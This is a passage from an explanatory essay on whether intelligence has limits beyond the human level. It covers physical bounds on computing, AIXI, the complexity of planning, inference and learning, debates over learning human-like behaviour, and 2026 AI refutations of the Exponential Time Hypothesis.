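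Most published estimates of the brain's computing rate are much lower, but they differ by large factors. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the human retina with computer-vision programs that did similar work, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and arrived at about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2005. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several methods for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020 and concluded that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain at its tasks, with 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a cell-by-cell simulation of a brain would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second to reproduce when each neuron fires, and about 10²² to reproduce each neuron's electrical behaviour in detail.

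The advantage of a perfect machine over the brain at the same power depends on how many erasures each operation takes. An erasure destroys a single bit, whereas the operations in Carlsmith's estimate are additions and multiplications of whole numbers or decimals, each of which involves many bits. Twenty watts could power 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If one operation takes 10,000 erasures, that allows 7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, 700 times Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵. With his highest figure, the factor falls to seven. If one operation took only one erasure, the factor would be seven million with his central figure and 700 million with his lowest.

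The estimates describe how much computing it would take to imitate a brain, not operations that the brain itself carries out. Imitating a physical process can take far more computing than the process itself performs, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom's most detailed figure can exceed the number of erasures that a brain's power supply could support. Landauer's bound also applies only to erasing information, so a "reversible" computer that never discarded any could in principle use even less energy. Physics therefore leaves room for more computing per watt, probably a lot, but nobody can give a reliable factor.

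The physical limits on computing speed are so far above the brain's speed that the exact units hardly matter. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann used quantum theory and the energy contained in matter to argue that a kilogram of anything can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, more than 10³⁵ times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The laptop would have to convert its entire mass into energy to run at this speed, so the figure is a limit rather than a workable design. Shah and colleagues report Lloyd's conclusion that computing power cannot keep doubling every 18 months beyond about 2250. A looser calculation by Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, based on the resources any civilization could reach in an expanding universe, allows about 600 years of such growth. The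 difficulty of making, powering and cooling chips will matter long before either date.

### The best possible mind on paper

Physics limits how fast a mind can compute but not how well it could use each step. For that, theorists have a different maximum, based on the mathematical score for intelligence that Legg and Hutter set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In their framework an agent acts, and its environment replies with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is the Two Coins Game, in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land and wins a dollar for each correct guess. An environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer could work out, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1. The agent's intelligence, written Υ, is:

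Υ = the sum, over all such environments, of 2⁻ᴷ × *V*

Here *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 20-bit environment counts about a thousand times as much as a 30-bit one. The weighting favours agents that try simple explanations first. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should predict 10, even though a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess.

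AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and drops those that conflict with what it has observed. It then works out how much reward each possible course of action would bring under each remaining hypothesis, averages those rewards with more weight on simpler hypotheses, and takes the action with the highest average. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI gets the highest reward on average, not in every environment. Its method of prediction also makes the fewest mistakes on average for a given amount of data.

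No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* in every case. To be sure that a program is the shortest one to produce some output, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those run for a very long time and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which is which. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved the stronger result that, under the standard definition, no program can eventually settle on AIXI's choices, even if it can keep revising its guesses forever. One difficulty is that two actions may have exactly the same value, which is hard to establish. They also describe a slightly weaker agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best. A program could approach this agent's choices over time, but nobody would know how close it had come.

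Although AIXI is incomputable, a computable agent can come as close to AIXI's maximum score as we like, provided that distant rewards count for little. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, using an agent that looks up AIXI's early moves in a stored table. But even with only two possible observations at each step, a table covering 100 steps would need more than 10³⁰ entries, and there is no general method for filling it in.

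Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also describes a bounded version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. This version is limited to programs up to *l* bits long that take at most *t* steps per decision. It runs all of them, about 2ˡ, and acts on the output of the highest-rated one, so each decision takes about 2ˡ × *t* steps. With *l* at 168 bits, the length of 21 typed characters, there are about 4 × 10⁵⁰ programs. Lloyd's laptop would need most of a second to run them all for one step each.

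Before it can start, the bounded version must also find proofs that the programs don't overestimate their own performance. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* estimates that this search takes about *P*² × 2ᴾ steps for proofs up to *P* bits long. Researchers have built more practical approximations, but the theory provides no efficient way to reach the maximum it defines. Hutter acknowledges that applying it to the delivery driver's route problem replaces an NP-complete problem with an uncomputable one.

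### A maximum without a distance

We don't know how humans score on this measure, and how far they fall below AIXI would depend on the programming language used to define *K*, called the *reference machine*. Changing the machine lengthens a program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to the other. This hardly matters when we measure the complexity of a long file, but a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight in the score by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the score depends almost completely on the few environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

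Leike and Hutter constructed an extreme case in which one environment has 99.9% of the weight. In that environment, one first move leads to the maximum reward forever and the other leads to no reward. Every agent therefore scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first move. They used similar constructions to prove that an AIXI designed for one machine can score close to the minimum on another, and that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum on some machine.

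It follows that if human behaviour is computable, humans are almost at the ceiling on some reference machine. This isn't a serious argument for the strong limit, because the machines in these proofs have the favoured behaviour written into them. A machine that favoured humans would have to contain something like a complete description of a human. We can dismiss such machines as contrived, but nobody has found a reference machine that is clearly the natural choice. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to average over all reference machines, but the average he was looking for doesn't exist.

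*Universal Intelligence* does not settle how high humans would score on its measure. Humans should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs. We could restrict the measure to tasks that humans care about, as Genewein and colleagues suggest, but a strict version of that would lose many of the guarantees that make AIXI a maximum. The formal theory establishes that a best agent exists and describes how it would behave, but we cannot use it to work out how close humans are to that maximum.

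### The "no human ceiling" assumption

AI developers have to plan without a measurement of how far human intelligence is from the maximum. Shah and colleagues base Google DeepMind's safety plan partly on the "no human ceiling" assumption that AI will keep improving at a task after it equals the most capable human. They give three reasons for this assumption.

AI has already passed the best humans at several tasks, including chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, about 760 points above Magnus Carlsen's record. That is slightly higher than the estimates of perfect play that Magnus Vinding cites, so those estimates may be too low and chess may have more headroom than he assumed. However, programs earn their ratings mainly against other programs, so their scale may not match the human one exactly.

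Their second reason is that AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman performance should spread to more tasks. Their main example was OpenAI's o1 model from 2024, which did better than 89% of competitors on a set of programming contest problems. More recent achievements are far stronger. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

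The last reason is that Shah and colleagues looked for a principled argument that AI would stop improving at the human level and didn't find one. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". Even so, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the ceiling is exactly at the human level, since many superhuman systems use methods quite unlike ours. But the assumption amounts only to weak headroom, because AI could pass the best human at every task and then stop just above that level.

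A candidate for the missing argument appears in the later report from the same company. Alexander Lerchner, one of its authors, has proposed an "abstraction barrier": AI trained mainly on human writing may be unable to form basic concepts that humans haven't already formed. The report asks us to imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that this model could work out general relativity. If they are right, a single AI system might level off near the human level. This would be a limit on one way of training machines, however, and the report expects that other methods or large groups of AI systems might get past it. (How much any mind could learn without new observations is a separate question.)

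### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues give a more positive reason to expect AI to pass the human level, at least when many systems work together. Digital minds have several advantages that grow as computers improve:

- They can take in and produce information much faster. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster on faster hardware, or follow more lines of thought at once on more of it.
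- They can have much larger working memories, and they can already memorise large parts of the internet.
- They can move to a better computer, or spread across several.
- Engineers can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and can pause, store and restart them.
- Identical copies can share what they learn directly, by combining the changes that experience makes to each one.

A group of digital researchers could therefore grow twentyfold within hours if enough computers were available. The report sets a high standard for superintelligence to account for such groups. A superintelligent system would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and work perhaps ten times faster than they did.

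Digital hardware has drawbacks too. Analogue devices, which compute with continuously varying signals, could in principle use less energy. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, argues that humans think in deep abstractions partly because we communicate so slowly that we have to build rich internal models of other people and the world. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of raw data has less need for such models and might never develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to pass on some of our abstractions, but they don't know whether that will be enough.

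The same report lists limits on any superintelligence, but they rarely settle practical questions. For example, nobody can work out from Landauer's bound or the speed of light whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a complete human brain.

A gigawatt data centre or a million copies of a mind can raise computing power far above a brain's, but the results may improve by much less. Yampolskiy gives the example of draughts, which researchers have solved completely, so extra hardware can't improve play there any more than it can in noughts and crosses. On hard problems, the benefit of more computing varies from one problem to another. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and the best strategy is to guess one head every time. A child can find that strategy, and a machine running at Lloyd's limit could do no better, since it would still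 get half its guesses wrong.

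## What does complexity theory prove about planning, reasoning and learning?

Even the fastest machine that physics allows cannot get far by trying every possibility. Complexity theorists have proved that, if P and NP differ, no cleverer method can always avoid such a search for the general form of planning, reasoning from evidence or learning.

### Planning

STRIPS, a planning language that the Stanford Research Institute developed around 1971, describes the world as a list of conditions that are each true or false. Every action requires some conditions to hold beforehand and makes some conditions true or false. With toy blocks, for example, moving block C from block A to the table requires that C is on A and nothing is on C. Afterwards, C is on the table and nothing is on A. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting situation to a goal.

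Computer scientists usually prove that a problem is hard by *reduction*, which means rewriting every case of a known hard problem as a case of the new one. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, used a reduction to link planning to logic, and a small example about party invitations can follow his recipe. A host is choosing among Ann, Ben and Cara under three rules:

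1. Ann or Ben comes.
2. Ann stays away or Cara comes.
3. Ben stays away or Cara stays away.

Logicians call each rule a clause and the three together a formula. To turn the formula into a planning problem, start with no decisions about the guests and no rules ticked. The goal is to tick all three rules, using only these actions:

| Action | What must hold first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invite a guest | The host hasn't crossed the guest off | The guest is on the list |
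| Cross off a guest | The host hasn't invited the guest | The guest is off the list |
| Tick rule 1 | Ann is on the list, or Ben is | Rule 1 has a tick |
| Tick rule 2 | Ann is off the list, or Cara is on it | Rule 2 has a tick |
| Tick rule 3 | Ben is off the list, or Cara is | Rule 3 has a tick |

One plan is to invite Ann, tick rule 1, invite Cara, tick rule 2, cross off Ben and tick rule 3. A host who starts by inviting Ben and Cara gets stuck, because rule 3 requires one of them to be crossed off and no action withdraws an invitation.

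The host can tick every rule exactly when some choice of guests satisfies them all, and the recipe works for any number of guests and rules. With 100 guests and 400 rules that each name up to three people, there are more than 10³⁰ possible guest lists, but the planning problem has at most 1,400 actions, which a computer can write down in an instant. A fast method for every planning problem would therefore also give a fast method for every formula of this kind. Deciding whether such a formula can be satisfied is NP-complete, so planning is NP-hard.

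General planning is probably even harder. The host's actions never undo anything, so the host never needs a plan with more steps than there are conditions, and a computer can check such a plan quickly. When actions can undo earlier ones, even the shortest plan may be too long to carry out. The method for solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle is easy to learn, but even the most intelligent solver needs at least 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves to move a stack of 64 discs, which would take about 585 billion years at one move a second.

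Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means the problem belongs to PSPACE and is at least as hard as everything else in it. He proved the hardness by describing a simple computer as a planning problem. The conditions record what is in each memory cell and what the computer is about to do, a few actions carry out each step, and the goal is for the computer to answer yes. A method that solved every planning problem could therefore answer any question a computer can answer with polynomial memory.

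Bylander showed that planning belongs to PSPACE by splitting plans in half. To find out whether any plan of at most a billion steps reaches the goal, a computer can try each possible halfway situation and check whether half a billion steps are enough for each half. It checks each half by splitting it again, and so on. After about 30 rounds of halving, only single steps are left. The computer has to remember only about 30 situations at a time, though trying all the possibilities may take an impractically long time.

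Planning can stay hard even when the actions are simple. It is still PSPACE-complete if each action depends on at most two conditions and changes at most two. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2014 proof that this remains true if each action changes only one. If each action also depends on only one condition, the problem is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it is PSPACE-complete. Edelkamp and colleagues used a logic-solving program to find how long the shortest plan can be when actions are this simple. With five conditions, the maximum was 29 steps, compared with 31 for a plan that passes through every situation once. With six conditions, it was 39, compared with 63. The widening gap fits an earlier conjecture that plans for such problems never need to be exponentially long.

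Some restrictions do make planning easy. Anyone can rearrange toy blocks by putting them all on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but this may hardly matter. If the builder moves only the blocks that are out of place or sit above one that is, no block has to move more than twice. Any plan must move each of these blocks at least once, so even a perfect planner could save no more than half the moves.

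Bylander stressed that his results don't depend on how a planner works. They apply to a person, a language model or a superintelligence, but only if it has to handle every problem that the planning language can describe. He also noted that fast methods solve most problems under certain assumptions about which ones arise.

### Planning with hidden facts

STRIPS assumes that the planner knows the starting situation and that actions always work. In a *Markov decision process*, each action instead leads to new states with known probabilities, and the planner tries to do as well as possible on average. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied these problems in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). If the planner always knows the current state, a computer can find the best strategy in polynomial time. It works out the best last action for each state, then the best second-last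 action, and so on back to the start. (The time is polynomial in the number of states, which can itself be huge, since 30 true-or-false conditions give about a billion states.)

The problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the planner sees only part of the state. A doctor who sees symptoms and test results but not the disease may have to base each decision on everything observed so far. With two possible results per test, 30 tests can produce about a billion histories, and the best strategy may need a separate response to each. A planner that sees nothing has a somewhat easier, NP-complete problem, because its plan is a single list of actions and a computer can check how well a list does on average.

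Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even unlimited computing in advance would most likely not let a planner with limited memory act optimally in real time. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the planning problem, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best unless certain complexity classes turn out to be equal. Planning is even harder for teams whose members see different things and cannot pool what they see. Computer scientists have proved, without any unproved assumption, that no polynomial-time method solves every case of this problem.

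These results support Walsh's argument that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problem well, or even approximately. However, the results concern the worst case, and a heuristic may still do well on most of the patients a doctor sees.

### Reasoning from evidence

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each fact. A medical network might link flu to fever and coughing. Inference means calculating the probability of one fact given others we have observed, such as the probability that a feverish patient has flu. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard.

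The party rules can show why. Suppose each guest tosses a fair coin to decide whether to come. For each rule, the network has a fact that is true if the guests' choices satisfy that rule, and a final fact is true if all the rules hold. Two of the eight possible guest lists satisfy the rules, Ann with Cara and Ben alone, so the final fact has a probability of 1/4. In general, the probability is above zero exactly when a suitable list exists. Exact inference therefore gives the number of suitable lists as well as whether there is one.

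We could roughly estimate the chance that all the rules hold by simulating 10,000 parties and counting how often they do. The estimate would usually be within one percentage point of the right answer. This method no longer works for estimating how likely Ann is to come *given* that all the rules hold, because we have to throw away every simulated party that breaks a rule. With 50 guests and only one suitable list, we would keep about one party in 10¹⁵.

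Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no cleverer method avoids this problem in every case unless NP problems are easy. Suppose a method always estimates such probabilities with an error of less than 0.5, and we use it to estimate how likely Ann is to come, given that all the rules hold. The true probability is 0.5, so the method might give 0.6. Because the error is less than 0.5, the true probability must be above zero, so some suitable list includes Ann. We put her on the list and estimate Ben's probability next. It is now zero, so the estimate must be below 0.5 and we leave him off. Cara's probability is then 1, so her estimate must be above 0.5 and we add her. Three estimates have produced a suitable guest list, and 100 guests would take 100 estimates. Even guaranteed estimates as poor as these are therefore NP-hard to produce.

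A mind might avoid calculating probabilities by drawing guesses at random, choosing likely explanations more often than unlikely ones. In Bayesian networks this is probably no easier, because someone could estimate the probabilities by counting how often each guess came up. But *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, an explainer from Princeton, says that some other models allow fast sampling even though their probabilities are hard to calculate. A mind could act sensibly on a sample from such a model without knowing the exact probabilities.

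Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that finding proofs will remain difficult for computers for essentially the same reason it is difficult for people. No algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from the usual axioms of mathematics. A computer can check all possible proofs in order of length, but if the statement has no proof, the search never ends.

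Dean and Naibo also argued that AI's successes in mathematics came from brute-force search and were limited to statements of a simple logical form. The AI proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations doesn't easily fit that description. Such successes don't contradict the theorem about algorithms, which concerns a method that would settle every statement. But the theorem has always applied to human mathematicians too, and it gives no way to tell which open problems are out of reach.

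### Learning

A learner can fail because it has too little data, or because it has plenty but no feasible way to find the pattern in it. Complexity theorists study the second kind of failure. One of their best-known results concerns artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units that add up weighted inputs and respond if the total is high enough. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers for a set of examples.

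In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights let a network of only three units fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. Two of the units read the inputs, and the third accepts an example only if both of them do. The proof starts from the hard puzzle of splitting a crowd into two teams so that no group of friends ends up entirely on one team. Each person becomes an example that the network must reject, and each group of friends becomes an example that it must accept. If the network fits the examples, each input-reading unit rejects the members of one team. If a whole group were on one team, the unit that rejects each member would also reject the group, because it adds up their inputs. Finding weights that fit every example therefore solves the puzzle.

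This theorem concerns a network of one particular size, and a larger network may fit the same examples easily. But a larger network can't help with every pattern. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that some fairly simple functions are hard to learn by any method, if standard cryptography is secure. With public-key encryption, anyone can scramble a message using a published key, but only the owner of a secret key can read it. A learner can therefore make millions of examples by scrambling its own messages. A small program that contains the secret key can recover the originals, so the rule to be learned is simple. But a learner that used the examples to read new messages, or even to guess their contents noticeably better than chance, would have broken the encryption.

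If the encryption is secure, this is a real limit on every mind. But cryptographers deliberately make the patterns in their codes hard to find, and nobody has shown that the patterns in languages, faces or diseases are hard to find in the same way.

### Human minds face the same theorems

People plan journeys, diagnose illnesses and learn languages with brains that are subject to all these theorems. Bylander opened his paper by observing that "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations". The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij developed this idea in 2008 as the *tractable cognition thesis*, which holds that human minds solve only problems that can be solved with realistic amounts of time and memory. If the thesis is right and P and NP differ, people must be solving easier special cases of planning, inference and learning, making mistakes on some of the hard ones,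 or both.

Cognitive scientists use the thesis to test their theories. If a theory implies that people solve an intractable problem, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) recommends looking for a small change to the theory that makes the problem tractable. For example, one theory treats guessing other people's goals from their actions as inference in a Bayesian network. This inference is intractable in general if people have many goals at once, but tractable when one combination of goals is highly probable. The revised theory predicts that we can infer the goals of someone who has many only when their actions clearly point to one combination.

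The thesis supports the weak limit, because a machine couldn't solve these problems in general either. But it also undermines the complexity argument for the strong limit. Bylander's proof that planning is PSPACE-complete applies to chimpanzees as much as to humans, yet humans plan much better. To do so, they only had to handle more of the planning problems that came up, not solve every possible one. Computational hardness didn't prevent humans from surpassing chimpanzees in intelligence, and none of the theorems gives a reason why it should prevent another mind from surpassing us.

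There may still be little room left, because humans might already handle nearly all the problems that are both useful and tractable. The theorems don't imply this, so a defender of the strong limit would need evidence for it. Bylander's results suggest the opposite, at least for planning. He found three easy kinds of planning problem that seem to need quite different methods, and he expected researchers to discover many more. A mind that knew more of these methods and recognised more quickly which one to use would plan better than we do without solving any intractable problem.

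### Can AI learn to be like us?

van Rooij and colleagues themselves draw a much more pessimistic conclusion about AI. They argue that producing human-like AI by training it on human behaviour is intractable, even under ideal conditions. They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who can collect as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The authors also assume that a program for human-like behaviour exists, and their result holds even if it runs quickly. Her only problem is to find such a program.

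Van Rooij and colleagues set a very low standard for success. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in any given situation, a program that chose at random would be right 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat this by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex, and her method for producing the program is allowed to fail most of the time. Their result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, is that no tractable method can do even this.

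Their proof is another reduction. It starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which supplies a stream of questions with yes-or-no answers. The problem guarantees that either some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does meaningfully better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. A 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable.

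If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that worked, we could give it the questions and answers as if they were situations and human behaviours, then test the resulting program on new questions. If the program got 60% of them right, a perfect program would have to exist. If many attempts never did noticeably better than 50%, we could be confident that there wasn't one. Her method would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so no such method can exist.

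Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and expect them to fail in exponentially many situations, even if they look impressive.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the proof and its conclusion concern different problems. The reduction works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn from any source of examples that a computer can sample from in polynomial time, including the artificial questions in Perfect-vs-Chance. But to produce human-like AI, the method only has to learn from human behaviour, which is highly structured. People who play chess, for example, nearly always make legal moves. A method could therefore learn from human behaviour and still fail on Perfect-vs-Chance.

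Guerzhoy tests the argument by applying it to other tasks. If we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the same proof would show that learning to recognise those photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular logic formula hard because satisfying formulas is NP-complete in general. The party rules, for example, each name at most two guests, and a fast algorithm solves such formulas, known as 2-SAT, however many guests there are.

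Van Rooij and colleagues say that they gave Dr. Ingenia an easier task than real engineers have, which would make their result a lower limit on the real difficulty. The task is easier in some ways, because the data are perfect and the standard for success is low. But it is much harder in another way, because the method has to work for nearly every source of examples, not only for human behaviour.

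One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, because a person with enough time, pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, including the kind that is hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that this is enough. The computation may become much easier to learn if the examples include people's written working. Without the working, the task can become impossible for reasons that hardly matter for building an intelligent machine. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person had scrambled with a secret random key.

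A repaired proof would also have to account for *inductive bias*, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. No method is best at learning every possible pattern, but a method whose biases suit its subject can learn quickly. Some early successes in image recognition relied on networks whose structure suited natural images. Children learn human-like behaviour from a few years of examples, presumably because human brains also have suitable biases. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody has proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and that engineers might never find the right biases for a human-like AI.

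Even a repaired theorem would be weak evidence about whether intelligence can go far beyond the human level, because it would concern how closely a machine can resemble us, not how well it can achieve goals. A machine could learn from its own experience instead of human examples, and it could be more capable than any human without thinking or behaving like one, as the best chess programs are at chess.

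## How secure are the assumptions behind the hardness results?

Most hardness results depend on an unproven conjecture, such as that P and NP differ. Computer scientists have proved some limits unconditionally, but few of those concern problems that anyone needs to solve. In late 2026, AI systems settled several famous conjectures, proving some and disproving others.

### Limits that need no conjecture

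In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem*, which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. The proof uses a program whose input is the text of another program, *n* characters long. It runs the other program on that text for up to *n*² steps and then gives the opposite answer. Running another program adds only a little work, so it can finish within *n*³ steps if the text is long enough, and we can add blank lines to a text that is too short. No program that always finishes within *n*² steps can solve the same problem, because the two programs would give opposite answers when the input is the faster program's own text. A similar argument shows that some problems need exponential time.

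Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, for chess generalized to boards of any size, deciding who can force a win from a given position takes exponential time in the worst case. Their proof relies on games that can last exponentially many moves. If a rule ends every game after a polynomial number of moves, the problem belongs to PSPACE, and nobody has proved that any problem in PSPACE needs more than polynomial time.

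Bylander's result on planning also depends on an unproven assumption, since it makes STRIPS planning hard only if P and PSPACE differ. This assumption is safer than P ≠ NP because PSPACE contains NP. If P equalled PSPACE, it would also equal NP, but as far as anyone knows, P could equal NP and still be smaller than PSPACE.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP differ, the time needed to solve NP-hard problems might grow only slightly faster than a polynomial. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula can be satisfied when each of its clauses involves at most three variables. An example is deciding whether any guest list can satisfy a set of party rules that each name up to three guests.

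With *n* guests there are 2ⁿ possible lists. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps. For 100 guests, this reduces the number of steps from about 10³⁰ to about 8 × 10²⁰. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was that such improvements have a limit, meaning that for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest formulas.

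On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had proved the hypothesis false. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model had found its algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. Both companies' algorithms count the solutions as well as finding out whether there are any. Apart from less important factors, the number of steps is

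2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √log *n*)

where *C* is a constant and the logarithms are to base 2. The fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so for any *c*, however small, the algorithm eventually takes fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps. But it shrinks extremely slowly. The table gives the exponent as a share of *n*, taking *C* to be 1. The real constant is larger.

| Method | *n* = 1 million | *n* = 2¹⁰⁰ | *n* = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
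|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every assignment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The 1985 method | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The new bound | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| A polynomial method taking *n*³ steps | 0.00006 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The last row shows why the new bound does not affect P ≠ NP. For a million variables, a method that took *n*³ steps would need about 2⁶⁰ steps, whereas the new bound is about 2⁹⁶⁷⁰⁰⁰ even with the generous constant.

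### How the algorithm works

Anthropic's algorithm turns the search for a solution into a large sum. As a rough illustration, suppose the host divides the party rules among several assistants. Each assistant makes a table, entering 1 for every set of choices that satisfies their rules and 0 for the rest. Assistants with rules about the same guest must agree on whether that guest comes. For every combination of choices on which the assistants agree, the host multiplies their entries, then adds up the products. Each product is 1 if every rule holds and 0 otherwise, so the total is the number of suitable guest lists.

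The agreements make this sum hard to calculate because they tie all the tables together. Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* how the algorithm loosens them. It replaces a batch of agreement checks with an exact sum of simpler terms, some positive and some negative. Each term lets the host combine the tables with little computation in its own order. The algorithm then merges groups of tables and repeats the process on the merged tables.

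Each extra round squares the number of tables and multiplies the exponent, measured per shared choice, by about 0.71. Ten rounds therefore cut the exponent to about 1/32 of its original size, but a method that began with four tables would then need 4¹⁰²⁴ of them, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Both companies also wrote their proofs in a form that Lean, a program that checks proofs, can verify. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim, and statements about running time are awkward to formalize. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. A calculation that applies a few simple operations to the results of fast calculations is obviously fast too, but a formal proof has to establish this for an exact model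 of a computer. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked OpenAI's formal statement and found it correct. The running time in the formal statement is slightly slower than the one in the paper, but still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Within two days of the announcements, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof.

### Too slow for any computer

Voss (2026) reported in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm, by the company's own analysis, beats brute force only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. Majdoddin cites a different remark from Anthropic's paper, that the bound beats brute force only when log *m* exceeds 8,000, where *m* is the number of clauses. That is about 10²⁴⁰⁰ clauses if the logarithm is base 2. Majdoddin also estimates that, with as many clauses as variables, the method as Anthropic wrote it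 starts to beat brute force at 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, or about 10¹⁰¹⁹². Voss's figure may be a rounded version of this estimate.

For general 3-SAT, even 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is much too low. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's method overtakes the best older ones at about 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables, a number with more than 600 billion digits. He found improvements that lower both thresholds, but the smaller is still about 2⁴²⁰ clauses. He also proved, using a simplified measure of the computation required, that no algorithm in a family that includes Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. OpenAI's algorithm is no more practical. Szeider calculated that it tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that could fit in a computer's memory.

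Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use. So far, the refutation has not made hard problems easier to solve in practice, for the delivery driver or anyone else.

### Which results depended on the hypothesis?

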